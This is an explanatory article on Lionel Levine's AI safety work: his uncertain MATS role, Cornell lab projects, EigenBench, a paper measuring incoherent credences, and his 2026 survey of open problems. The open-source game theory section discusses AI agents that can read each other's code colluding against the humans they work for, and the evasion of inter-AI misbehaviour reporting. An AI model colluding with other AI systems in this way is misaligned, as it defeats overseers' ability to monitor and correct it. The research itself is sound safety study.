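# Lionel Levine and MATS: mentoring, research directions and scholar projects

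## Who Levine is, how MATS works and what the record shows

Lionel Levine is a professor of mathematics at Cornell University who works on probability and, more recently, on AI safety. He received his PhD from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2007 and later held a von Neumann Fellowship at the Institute for Advanced Study (IAS) in Princeton. His mathematical research is about how and why large patterns emerge from simple local rules, according to IAS's *Lionel Levine*. In Expertise Finder's *Lionel Levine, Cornell University*, he describes his approach as finding a mathematical model that isolates one or a few features of pattern formation, then analysing that model. At IAS he planned to study systems of particles in which two or more scales of time and length interact, along with proof systems and computational complexity. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended $342,645 to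 Cornell for his AI safety research, according to its *Cornell University AI Safety Research*.

The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors for about three months of research. There is no confirmation that Levine has ever been a mentor there. He is not on the list of mentors that MATS announced for Summer 2023, he is not an author of any paper that MATS lists for its Winter 2023–24 cohort, and the acknowledgments of three of his AI safety papers do not mention MATS. He could still have had a role, since MATS has had more than a hundred mentors and its public descriptions of their work often leave out their names. Levine's publicly documented mentoring took place at Cornell, outside MATS.

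### How MATS works

MATS is organized into streams, each made up of one or more mentors and the scholars (now called fellows) they supervise. Applicants first apply to one or more of seven tracks, which are broad areas such as Empirical, Theory or Biosecurity. Those who advance can then apply to as many streams within the tracks as they like. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, the process resembles applying to PhD supervisors, and a stream may add its own interviews, work tests, coding assessments or writing samples. Mentors therefore have considerable say over whom they take, and their preferences differ. On the Theory track, where a mathematician would most naturally mentor, MATS wants people who can write proofs and who will tolerate problems where much of the work is finding the right formal definition. One mentor there rates applicants roughly by multiplying philosophical skill by mathematical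 skill, so it is hard to make up for a near-zero in either.

The main phase is full-time and lasts 10 to 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. Scholars meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. Some streams offer much more. One Theory mentor also holds a two-hour group meeting every week, and another works alongside scholars in person about two days a week. Most scholars also meet weekly with a research manager, employed by MATS, who helps them plan and clear obstacles. Scholars traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their results at a symposium at the end.

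How a scholar ends up with a project depends almost entirely on the stream:

- At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, mentor and scholar talk through the options and choose one that suits both the centre's research goals and the scholar's preferences.
- In the stream run by staff of the AI company Anthropic, researchers pitch projects at an opening session, scholars spend about a week trying some out, and assignments follow in the second week.
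- The mentors of a stream on cybersecurity benchmarks set the direction themselves and leave the tactics to the scholar.
- A mentor in interpretability, the study of how a trained neural network represents and computes things internally, refuses to assign a direction at all. This mentor's reasoning, in an earlier description of the Theory track by MATS, is that people do good research on questions they already care about.

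Scholars who show promise can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months, which starts about two weeks after the main phase. In recent cohorts, MATS accepted roughly 80% of extension applicants. The extension matters when tracing a mentor's influence because a paper that began in a ten-week project may appear a year or more later.

The Winter 2023–24 cohort had 63 scholars and 20 mentors, 16 of them new to the programme, according to MATS. *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* reports that 38% of scholars picked mentorship as the most valuable element, more than picked any other, and that scholars rated it 8.1 out of 10 on average.

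### The evidence on a MATS role

The evidence that Levine had no role is strongest for Summer 2023. When the programme, then called SERI MATS, opened applications for that cohort, it named fifteen mentors, including Neel Nanda, Evan Hubinger and Victoria Krakovna, but not Levine. MATS's *Summer 2023* also gives the final number of mentors as fifteen, so unless one mentor replaced another after the announcement, Levine did not mentor that summer.

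The evidence for the following winter is less direct. MATS names only a few of the twenty mentors, but it lists nineteen papers from the cohort with all their authors, and mentors tend to be among them. Krakovna and Nanda, both mentors the summer before, are each the last author of two. Levine is not an author of any. This is some evidence that he wasn't a mentor that winter, but not strong evidence, because the papers are spread unevenly. Adrià Garriga-Alonso is the last author of four, and some of the twenty mentors probably have no paper on the list.

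After that, the programme grew much faster than the public evidence about who mentored in it. MATS's *Summer 2025* reports 57 mentors, and MATS planned for 100 in Summer 2026. In 2026 the Theory track covered agency and trust, the mathematics of neural networks, AI welfare and proofs that an AI system's output is correct. No stream description mentions Levine, but mentors often write these texts in the first person or give only a first name, so a missing surname means little. Levine is also absent from ten mentor biographies on the MATS website, but most of those ten people work on biosecurity, a group unlikely to include a probabilist. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Levine mentored in Summer 2024, Winter 2024–25 or Winter 2026.

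In *Math for AI safety*, a survey of open problems, Levine (2026) recommends MATS to newcomers, along with SPAR, another programme that pairs beginners with mentors for a first research project. The recommendation is one sentence in a list of courses, institutes and funders, and Levine claims no role in either programme. In the acknowledgments, Levine thanks Jesse Hoogland, a new MATS mentor in Winter 2023–24, for "many inspiring conversations". Levine therefore knows someone from the programme, but neither this connection nor the recommendation is evidence that Levine ran a stream.

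The earlier papers don't show a link to MATS either. *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) thanks eight individuals and no programme. *EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025), on measuring the values of language models, has five authors, including Levine, all from Cornell. It credits a grant from Open Philanthropy and thanks five people for help in collecting human judgments. After a year or two, a mentor with an active stream would usually have at least one paper with a MATS scholar as co-author and an acknowledgement of the programme. These three papers have neither. That makes a long-running stream unlikely, but the papers would look the same if Levine had mentored a single recent cohort whose results are unpublished. A full list of mentors for the later cohorts, or a scholar's account of having worked with Levine, would settle the question.

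### Mentoring at Cornell

Math+AI @ Cornell is a lab of small research groups, typically three to six people each, that mix undergraduates, graduate students, postdocs and faculty. Levine mentored four of its eleven projects in Spring 2026, each with at least one co-mentor. Eleven people took part in those four projects. The lab has no stated link to MATS, and its groups do not require the multi-stage application or full-time commitment that MATS does.

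The project on "measuring AI motivations" addresses the familiar difficulty of telling what motivates a trained agent. For example, an agent rewarded for collecting coins in a game may have learned a habit that happened to go with coins during training, rather than a motivation to get coins. It may then keep that habit in a new environment where there are no coins to get. Levine, Chuwen Wang and three participants set out to define motivation without looking inside the agent. One definition uses the smallest change to the environment that makes the agent behave differently, and the other uses the smallest change to its training history that does so.

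Levine's project with Suvadip Sana, which studies a language model as a random process, is the closest to his older mathematics. He built his career on studying how simple local rules produce large-scale patterns. A masked language model such as BERT can fill in a missing word given all the others. At each step of the process, a random token (a word or part of one) is deleted from a text of fixed length, and the model fills the gap. This is a Markov chain, meaning that the next step depends only on the present state, and probabilists call this way of updating one site at a time Glauber dynamics. Lowering the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices less random, turns more and more texts into traps where the process stays for a long time. The group studies whether this change is a phase transition, an abrupt shift at some critical temperature, and whether the process can reveal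 the biases of a reward model, which scores a language model's answers during training.

A further project, with Uday Tyagi, uses software that recognises facial emotion to train a reward model for language models, so that a person's expression replaces an explicit rating. The fourth, on benchmarks and incentives, examines why AI companies compete on some published tests and ignore others, and what side effects follow. It also aims to build a public leaderboard on top of EigenBench, the most developed research from Levine's circle at Cornell. Several people worked on both EigenBench and the lab's projects. Sana co-wrote the EigenBench paper, and its first author, Jonathn Chang, mentored a different project in the lab. Alaa Daffalla, who helped collect the paper's human data, co-mentors the leaderboard project.

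EigenBench is a method for ranking language models on a trait such as kindness, where no answer key exists and reasonable judges disagree. Chang and colleagues have the models judge one another. The user supplies models, scenarios and a "constitution", which is a list of criteria for the trait. Two models answer a scenario without seeing the criteria. A third, which isn't told who wrote the answers, comments on each using the constitution, then picks a winner or declares a tie. It judges the answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts count as a tie.

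From about 30,000 such comparisons for each constitution, the researchers estimate a number $T_{ij}$ for every judge $i$ and every model $j$: the probability that $i$ would pick $j$'s answer as the best of the whole set. The scores $t_j$ then have to satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}.$$

A model's score is thus the trust that all the judges place in it, with each judge weighted by its own score. Although each score depends on the others, a standard theorem on matrices guarantees exactly one solution once the scores add up to 1. If each judge chose the model whose answer it preferred as the next judge, $t_j$ would be the share of the time that model $j$ served as judge in the long run. The researchers then convert the scores to a scale like the one for chess players, on which a model with an average share gets 1500 and a model with twice the average share gets about 1620.

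The weighting assumes that a kinder model is a better judge of kindness. Chang and colleagues find this plausible but concede that the same assumption may fail for other traits, since a plainspoken model need not be good at recognising plain speech. To test the method where right answers exist, they applied it to 448 graduate-level science questions and withheld the answers. The resulting ranking of 15 models could be turned into the true one with 12 swaps of neighbouring models. A random ranking would do at least as well about once in 200,000 tries. This is good evidence that the models' consensus can track competence, but weaker evidence about kindness, because models that share a bias would agree just as firmly. A comparison with human judges addresses this worry more directly. On average, people differed from the models about as much as they differed from one another.

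The results are less robust to the choice of scenarios. xAI's Grok 4 scored 1468 on questions from Reddit and 1559 on prompts that volunteers had written for a chatbot, which moved it from fourth to second among five models. Chang and colleagues call the scores "relatively consistent" across three sets of scenarios, which is true for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked first on all three. The Spring 2026 group intends to put a ranking like this on a public leaderboard, so it will have to decide whose questions to use.

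## 2023 to 2024: teaching AI safety and measuring incoherent beliefs

In December 2023, Levine spoke about AI safety to an online seminar for university mathematics teachers. In *Math (education) for AI safety*, Levine (2023) argued that many current mathematics majors will become AI engineers, so teachers should think about how to get them to wrestle with the moral side of their future work. He held that the direction of technological progress depends on individual people's choices, though he allowed that progress itself may be inevitable. He promised mostly questions and asked the audience to come prepared to debate.

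In October 2024, Levine gave a talk called "Math for AI Safety" at the Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge. His running example was Activated Random Walk, a probability model in which particles wander at random, fall asleep, and wake up when another particle lands on them. He used it to show what language models could and couldn't do on reasoning and coding tasks, then discussed research directions that might help align future systems with human well-being. Any shortcomings he showed are now two years old and reveal little about current models.

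Levine has also taught a course at Cornell called Mathematics for AI Safety, though its syllabus and dates are not publicly documented. The Fields Institute's *Mathematics for AI Safety* (2026) describes a graduate course of the same name that Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto is teaching from September to December 2026. Its recommended materials include the lecture notes from Levine's course, as well as notes by Roger Grosse of Toronto and Boaz Barak of Harvard.

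The main research from this period is *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs*, which Levine wrote with Rowan Hess and posted in December 2024. The paper is about how to measure how badly a set of probability estimates conflict, and how to find the consistent set that best represents them. It lists Hess at Cornell without giving a position, and Hess has no known link to MATS.

### Coherent credences

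A credence is the probability that a person or a model assigns to a claim. Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.7 in rain tomorrow and 0.5 in no rain. These credences are incoherent, meaning that no probability distribution could produce them, because they don't add up to 1. A bookmaker could profit by selling the forecaster two tickets, one for 70 cents that pays a dollar if it rains and one for 50 cents that pays a dollar if it doesn't. The forecaster considers both prices fair, pays $1.20 and gets back $1 whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book.

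Credences in several claims can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Each possible world makes every claim true or false, so it corresponds to a point whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. For rain and no rain, these points are (1, 0) and (0, 1). A probability distribution assigns weights to the possible worlds, so the coherent credences are exactly the weighted averages of these points. In the rain example, they form the line segment between the two points. With more claims, they form a polytope, a solid with flat sides.

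The flat sides are called facets, and Hess and Levine characterise them for any given set of events. Each facet corresponds to an inequality that coherent credences must satisfy. Take two claims, A and B, and the claim that both are true, with credences $x$, $y$ and $z$. There are four possible worlds, so the coherent set is a tetrahedron, and its four facets give

$$z \ge 0, \qquad z \le x, \qquad z \le y, \qquad z \ge x + y - 1.$$

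Credences of 0.6 in A, 0.7 in B and 0.2 in "A and B" satisfy the first three inequalities but not the last, which requires a credence of at least 0.3 in "A and B". The inconsistency is easy to miss because any two of the three credences are coherent on their own.

### The incoherence score

To measure how incoherent a set of credences is, Hess and Levine find the least loss between it and any coherent point. If the given credences are $p_1, \dots, p_n$ and $C$ is the coherent set, the score is

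$$\min_{q \in C} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(q_i, p_i),$$

where $\ell$ is a loss function that is zero when the two numbers agree. The point $q$ that achieves the minimum is also the natural correction of the original credences.

There is only one such point if the loss is strictly convex, meaning that the loss at the midpoint of two different points is always below the average of their losses. If two coherent points tied for the least loss, their midpoint would have an even lower loss. The midpoint would also be coherent, because the coherent set is convex, so there cannot be a tie.

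The rain forecaster's credences add up to 1.2. Under squared loss, $(q_i - p_i)^2$, removing the excess equally from both credences minimizes the total loss, so the nearest coherent pair is 0.6 and 0.4, and the score is $0.1^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.02$.

The correction makes the forecaster more accurate whether or not it rains. The Brier penalty is the squared difference between a credence and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0. If it rains, the total penalty is $0.3^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.34$ for the original pair and $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$ for the corrected pair. If it stays dry, the totals are $0.7^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.74$ and $0.6^2 + 0.6^2 = 0.72$. In both cases the correction reduces the penalty by 0.02, which equals the incoherence score.

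This follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The shortest path from the original point to the line of coherent points meets that line at a right angle, so the squared distance to either corner is the sum of the squared distance to the line and the squared distance along it. When the coherent set is a solid, the angle may be wider than a right angle, and correcting the credences can reduce the squared distance by more than the score. The credences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 have a score of about 0.003. Correcting them reduces the squared distance by that amount in the three worlds where A or B or both are true, and by 0.07 in the world where neither is.

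In 2009, Joel Predd and colleagues generalised this to every continuous, strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a penalty that a forecaster can expect to minimise only by reporting their real credence. They proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a strictly lower penalty in every possible world, and that no other set beats a coherent set in this way. This is a stronger reason to care about coherence than the Dutch book, because it doesn't require anyone to bet. But it doesn't show that the corrected credences are good, since a forecaster who gives rain in a desert a credence of 0.6 can be coherent and still badly wrong.

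### Choosing the loss

Squared loss treats a move from 0.5 to 0.6 the same as a move from 0.89 to 0.99, although the second cuts the chance of being wrong elevenfold. An alternative that Hess and Levine discuss is binary KL divergence, a standard measure from information theory of the mismatch between two yes-or-no distributions:

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

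Here $q$ is the candidate and $p$ the given credence. The order matters, since exchanging them gives a different loss, the transpose.

If one expert gives an event a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5, a coherent forecast must still assign it a single probability. Minimizing binary KL gives 0.75, while minimizing its transpose gives 0.7, the ordinary average of the two forecasts. Binary KL averages the log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. The experts' odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 1, so the geometric mean is 3 to 1, or a probability of 0.75. The more confident expert has more influence because odds grow quickly as a probability approaches 1.

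One argument for binary KL is that it matches the logarithmic penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Replacing both forecasts with 0.75 lowers their total penalty by 0.22 (using natural logarithms) whether or not the event occurs, and this again equals the incoherence score. Replacing them with 0.7 lowers the total penalty by 0.59 if the event doesn't happen but by only 0.09 if it does, which is less than the transposed loss of 0.20. Binary KL is therefore the right choice for someone who wants the score to be a guaranteed improvement in log penalty.

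Binary KL has a drawback when merging experts' forecasts, one of the paper's two applications. If one expert gives a probability of 0, the merged forecast must also be 0 no matter what the others think, since any other value has infinite loss. The transpose would average that 0 with the other forecasts. The better choice depends on whether an expert who gives a probability of 0 can be trusted to mean that the event is impossible.

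The method can also merge forecasts about different events. If one expert forecasts A, another forecasts B, and a third forecasts the combination of the two, the method puts all three numbers in one list and takes the nearest coherent point as the joint forecast.

### Finding the beliefs of a language model

The paper's other application is to language models. Developers would like to know what a model believes, which may differ from its output. One approach uses a probe, a simple function trained to estimate some quantity from a network's internal activations. Training a probe for truth usually requires statements that people have labelled true or false. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to train one without labels.

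Their method pairs each statement with its negation. The probe assigns probabilities $p_+$ and $p_-$ to the two, and training minimises the average over many pairs of

$$(p_+ + p_- - 1)^2 + \min(p_+, p_-)^2.$$

The first term penalises incoherence and is exactly twice the incoherence score under squared loss. For probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, the first term is 0.04. A probe could satisfy this term by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards 0. The hope is that a quantity inside the model that behaves like a truth value is the model's own record of what is true.

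Hess and Levine propose extending this loss to several probes and to events with richer logical relations than negation. Several probes that read the same statement are like several experts, and an incoherence score measures how much they disagree. Related events add constraints that pairs lack. A probe that has learned falsehood rather than truth does just as well on the original loss, because swapping every probability $p$ for $1 - p$ leaves the loss unchanged when the pairs are coherent. Adding the event "A and B" exposes the reversal. If the right probabilities for A, B and "A and B" are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the reversed probe gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which makes "A and B" more likely than either A or B.

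Hess and Levine did not test these extensions on a language model. They showed mathematically that a richer loss can rule out some bad probes, but left open the empirical question of whether training would then find something closer to belief.

If the incoherence remained large after training, the model might have no coherent beliefs about those events, or it might have them and the probes might be reading something else. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for the confidence that models report when asked. Either the underlying beliefs break the laws of probability, or the method of estimating those beliefs distorts them. A single score can't show which explanation is right, and low incoherence is also ambiguous.

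### The objection that coherence is not enough

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) argue that coherence alone is too weak to identify beliefs. They criticize the method of Burns and colleagues because many things other than belief are coherent, such as whether a sentence is true in a particular possible world, whether most Westerners believe it, and whether it is both true and easy to verify. They expect the problem to persist even with a larger and logically more varied set of sentences, which is the kind of extension that Hess and Levine propose.

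Testing more events would help rule out some of these rivals. A probe for "true and easy to verify" should give a low value both to the claim that the Milky Way has an even number of stars and to the claim that it has an odd number, which is incoherent. Majority opinion can also be incoherent, since most people may believe A and most may believe B while only a minority believes both. But no number of events would rule out the first example, a probe that tracks truth in a fictional world. Its incoherence score would be exactly zero, because every possible world is a corner of the coherent set. A model trained on a great deal of fiction, or one that represents what a particular speaker would say, could plausibly contain a representation of this kind. The objection therefore shows that a low score is not sufficient evidence of belief.

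There is also evidence that these methods fail in practice. In earlier experiments, Herrmann and Levinstein found that the probes of Burns and colleagues were not robust when sentences were rephrased with negations. Probes that another team trained on labelled truths had the same problem. They were over 80% accurate on common facts, but their accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences, even after some training on other negations.

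Herrmann and Levinstein still treat coherence as one of four requirements for a representation, all of which come in degrees. The representation should be accurate where the model can be expected to know the answer, and coherent across rephrasings and logical combinations. It should work the same way across subjects, and the model should use it in deciding what to output. Coherence has an advantage over accuracy because it can be tested without knowing the answers. That matters for disputed claims, such as whether Keynesian economics is broadly correct, where no labels exist and a model's opinion may be most interesting.

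No reply by Hess or Levine is known. Their score is most defensible as a test that a candidate for belief can fail, but cannot pass without other evidence. Their mathematics suits this use because it gives the size of a failure and identifies which inequality was broken.

### Reception and later measurements

The paper appears to have attracted little attention. It has no known published response, and Levine did not cite it in his 2026 survey, although he returned to the question of what an agent believes. The measure had predecessors. As *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) recounts, statisticians and philosophers had long measured incoherence by the distance from a set of probabilities to the nearest coherent ones, or by how much a bettor with limited stakes was guaranteed to lose. In 2015, De Bona and Finger proved that these two measures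 are equal when the distance is the sum of the absolute changes and each bet has its own limit. In the rain forecaster's case, moving 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 takes a total change of 0.2, which matches the bookmaker's guaranteed profit of 20 cents.

Other researchers have since applied measures of this kind to language models. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) asked models for the probabilities of events built from stock returns and calculated the largest profit that someone betting against those probabilities could guarantee. They found substantial incoherence, which increased when the events had richer logical relationships. Irrelevant details in the prompt could increase it tenfold. This suggests that much of the incoherence depends on how the question is asked, which makes it harder to treat any one set of answers as the model's beliefs. The experiment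 measured only stated forecasts, so it doesn't test the proposal to train probes on activations.

*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a milder result. Almost none of the models' probabilities were exactly coherent, but the adjustments needed to make them coherent were typically modest. The paper measures the distance from a model's probabilities to the nearest coherent set, averaged so that 0.05 means a typical adjustment of 0.05 per probability. This measure is close to Hess and Levine's score under squared loss. It also allows statements to have a third status besides true and false.

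The two findings are compatible. Andrews and Sarkar limit the total amount staked, so the guaranteed profit equals the largest change to any one forecast when the forecasts are made consistent in the way that keeps this largest change as small as possible. A set of forecasts with one bad conflict would score poorly on this measure but fairly well on an average. The studies also asked about different events, and the logical links between the stock-return questions made contradictions easier to find.

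Incoherence can also be used to detect errors before anyone knows the outcomes. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* uses it to bound calibration error, the gap between stated probabilities and how often events happen. If a forecaster says 0.7 for rain and 0.5 for no rain every day, the two forecasts are off by at least 0.2 in total, however often it rains, because the actual frequencies must add up to 1.

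In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) proposes training language models to avoid Dutch books with limited stakes. That could remove contradictions like those Andrews and Sarkar found. But training on coherence alone would reward a consistent falsehood as much as the truth, so models would also need training on what actually happened.

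## 2026: open problems for mathematicians new to AI safety

Levine's survey *Math for AI safety*, dated September 13, 2026, is the fullest public statement of the problems he offers to newcomers. He wrote it for working mathematicians with no experience of AI safety, and there is no sign that he has given its problems to MATS scholars. He arranged it by mathematical field so that a logician or geometer can go straight to a familiar subject, read about a known theorem and find an open problem. The eight problems are numbered MAIS-01 to MAIS-08, after his public Math for AI Safety repository, which contains their full context and many more problems.

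Levine is especially alarmed by the danger that people will gradually lose power without any single catastrophe. Competition pushes companies and governments to delegate to technology they don't understand, and institutions made up mostly of AI agents may stop serving human interests. In response, he wants AI systems to be legible, steerable and cooperative. A system is legible to the extent that researchers can understand how it represents concepts internally. At present they rely mostly on the text a model writes while reasoning. A system is steerable if developers and users can change its behaviour predictably with simple interventions while it runs. The usual technique, adding a fixed vector to the network's internal activations, is often unreliable. A system is cooperative if its dealings with people and other AI systems lead to broadly good outcomes for humanity, which depends on the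 whole society of humans and machines, not on one system alone. Levine chose dry terms because he thinks mathematicians could define and measure them. He concedes that many safety researchers feel these terms leave out something essential.

### Programs that read each other's code

MAIS-01 is about cooperation and starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 2 points, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets −1. Defecting therefore earns a player one point more whatever the other does, so two self-interested players each get 0 when they could have had 2.

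The game changes if the players are programs that can read each other's source code. A program called CliqueBot cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so no opponent can take advantage of it. But it would also defect against a program that does exactly the same thing and has one extra space in its code.

FairBot, which Barász and colleagues analysed in 2014, instead responds to behaviour, cooperating if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. The proofs are in Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that can also express facts about programs and proofs by encoding them as numbers. As long as PA proves only true statements about the programs, no opponent can exploit FairBot, because it cooperates only when it has a proof that its opponent does too. It is harder to see what two FairBots do, because each needs a proof about the other before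 it cooperates, so it seems that neither could start.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, shows that they cooperate. Write $\Box P$ for the arithmetical sentence "PA has a proof of $P$". The theorem is:

$$\text{if PA proves } \Box P \to P, \text{ then PA proves } P.$$

The premise looks harmless, since it only asserts that $P$ is true if it is provable. But PA can't establish even this much about a sentence unless it can prove the sentence itself. Now let $P$ be "both FairBots cooperate":

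1. If PA has a proof of $P$, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate, which makes $P$ true.
2. PA can verify this from the code of the two programs, so PA proves $\Box P \to P$.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves $P$.
4. The proof therefore exists, both FairBots find what they need, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence $\psi$ that is equivalent to "if this sentence has a proof, then $P$". Suppose $\psi$ has a proof. That proof can be checked within PA, so PA also proves $\Box\psi$, and the two together give a proof of $P$. This argument can itself be carried out within PA, so PA proves $\Box\psi \to \Box P$. Adding the premise $\Box P \to P$ gives $\Box\psi \to P$, which is equivalent to $\psi$, so PA proves $\psi$. This proof can also be checked within PA, which gives $\Box\psi$ and therefore $P$.

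### Proofs of limited length

FairBot searches forever against a program that always defects, because there is no proof of cooperation to find. In 2019 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, published an analysis of $\text{FairBot}_k$, a version that stops. It considers only proofs of at most $k$ symbols and defects if none shows that its opponent cooperates. Two copies cooperate once $k$ is large enough, but how large $k$ must be is an open question.

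The difficulty is that Löb's argument needs proofs about proofs. A proof of $\Box\psi$ in PA has to verify each step of the original proof of $\psi$, which takes more symbols. If proof length grew too quickly, $\text{FairBot}_k$ would reach its limit before finding the proof it needed.

In MAIS-01, Levine asks how long the shortest proof of $P$ can be if the premise $\Box P \to P$ has a proof of at most $k$ symbols. He wants the smallest function $F$ for which $F(k, |P|)$ symbols are always enough, where $|P|$ is the length of $P$. A polynomial bound with explicit constants, for one standard proof system, would let a programmer work out how much proof search two agents need. Levine also asks for an actual value of $k$ above which two copies of $\text{FairBot}_k$ cooperate.

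His suggested first computation doesn't require any of this theory. A newcomer would pick a weak proof system, write two specific agents, run the proof search with increasing limits $k$ and record the smallest $k$ at which the agents cooperate. Repeating this for longer agents would suggest whether the threshold grows polynomially with their length. The weak system matters because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with $k$, which makes an exhaustive search impractical in a system as rich as PA.

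The closest known work to a solution is *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, November 2026), which proves that two copies of $\text{FairBot}_k$, there called DupocBot, cooperate for every large enough $k$. The proof uses PA with two added symbols for the actions and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Of the project's 159,000 lines, 96,000 go to showing that if a statement has a proof of length $\ell$, the system can prove that it has one, in a length bounded by a polynomial in $\ell$ of degree 16. Such a bound grows quickly, but the argument applies it only to proofs that are tiny compared with $k$, so the resulting length stays within the limit.

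MAIS-01 remains open, however. Duclaux and colleagues proved that a threshold exists but didn't compute it. One step of their argument uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which guarantees that a proof exists without giving its length. They also didn't find the general function $F$.

Limiting the length of proofs creates another problem, because proving that a search fails can take a longer proof than the search allows. Suppose an opponent searches for a reason to defect, finds none and cooperates. $\text{FairBot}_k$ would have to prove within $k$ symbols that this search of length $k$ fails, and it is an open question in logic whether such short proofs exist. For this reason, Duclaux and colleagues could settle only 69 of the 78 pairings among twelve programs.

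More cooperation between AI systems may not be good for people. Levine warns that agents which can read each other might collude against the humans they work for. Duclaux and colleagues simulated this danger by giving eight programs partial information about their opponents and letting the more successful programs spread. In one setting, a program cooperated only if it thought there was at least an 80% chance that its opponent was one it was willing to cooperate with. When the information removed 47% of the uncertainty about who the opponent was, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Developers who want one AI system to report another's misbehaviour would want to prevent this kind of cooperation. A solution to MAIS-01 could therefore help predict collusion as well as arrange cooperation, though these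 programs are far simpler than language models.

### The other seven problems

MAIS-02 is about world-models, an agent's beliefs about how its environment works. A delivery drone with a harmless goal is still dangerous if its map shows a motorway as the delivery address. In 2024 Richens and Everitt proved that an observer who knows an agent's goal can often recover its model of cause and effect from its choices, provided the agent chooses well across many altered environments. For example, an agent might choose between two medical treatments, with a hidden variable determining which one works. The observer changes the odds of that variable and notes when the agent switches treatments. At that point the agent considers the two equally good, which gives an equation for its beliefs. The theorem assumes unlimited, exact answers from such experiments. The open problem is to find how many experiments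 are enough when each one reveals only a single action, starting with environments of two variables. Unlike Hess and Levine's incoherence score, this method doesn't need stated probabilities, but it doesn't show whether the agent represents the recovered model internally.

The next three problems are about learned features, the concepts that a network represents as directions in its activation space. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions if the directions overlap slightly. Levine gives the example of five features in a plane, pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. When two neighbouring features are active, reading off one of them gives 1.31 instead of 1. This error is tolerable if few features are active at once.

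- MAIS-03 asks when a sparse autoencoder, a common tool for finding such directions, recovers the true ones and when it merges features that tend to occur together.
- MAIS-04 asks how much performance a small network must give up to keep its directions from overlapping. The first case is whether penalising the average overlap during training also reduces the largest one.
- MAIS-05 concerns networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group, a basic object in algebra. They build their answers from some of the group's irreducible representations, which are its simplest components, but the selection changes from one training run to the next. The problem is to find the probability of each selection.

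The last three problems are about which solution training selects. Many settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new inputs. Singular learning theory uses a number $\lambda$ to measure how common the good settings are. The volume of settings whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$, so a smaller $\lambda$ means more good settings. With two weights $a$ and $b$, the loss $a^2 + b^2$ has a single best point and $\lambda = 1$, while the loss $a^2b^2$ is zero along two lines and has $\lambda = 1/2$. In Bayesian learning, which weighs settings by how well they fit the data, the solutions with the smallest $\lambda$ gain weight as data accumulate.

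- MAIS-06 asks whether these favoured solutions are also legible. In a small network that adds numbers on a clock with an odd number of hours, must every exact solution with the smallest $\lambda$ use a readable mechanism in which each active neuron carries a single frequency? The first case to settle is a five-hour clock and nine neurons.
- MAIS-07 tries to connect this theory to gradient descent, the method that developers actually use. In a simple linear network the training error falls in steps, with long plateaus in between. The task is to define a suitable version of $\lambda$ on each plateau, then prove or refute that it rises as the error falls.
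- MAIS-08 returns to the coin-collecting agent that illustrates the Cornell project on AI motivations. A network learns to play on a line where the coin is at the right-hand end except in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of training episodes. What is the probability that it learns to go right instead of going to the coin? This is open even for a network of width two.

In all eight problems, Levine reduces a safety question to a case small enough to prove or compute. For example, he turns the question of whether an AI system will pursue the goal its developers intended into one about a tiny network and a coin on a line. A mathematician can start on such a problem without knowing much about machine learning, and can tell when it is solved, but the answer may not carry over to large systems. Levine acknowledges this gap for singular learning theory, which is exact for Bayesian learning but not for gradient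 descent. Even a complete theory of which solution training selects wouldn't guarantee that it selects the intended behaviour rather than a shortcut that matches it on the training data.

### How AI systems drafted and checked the problems

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 wrote about 200 pages of open problems overnight while Levine slept. He then asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for the repository's master list. The survey also began as an AI draft. Claude Opus 4 read about 100 papers and wrote the sections in Levine's style, following a structure he supplied. Levine then edited the draft extensively.

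While checking the problem that became MAIS-01, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of the bounded version of Löb's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on July 28. Levine reports that Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version in Lean using a purpose-built proof calculus, and that their November paper proves one for a system based on PA.

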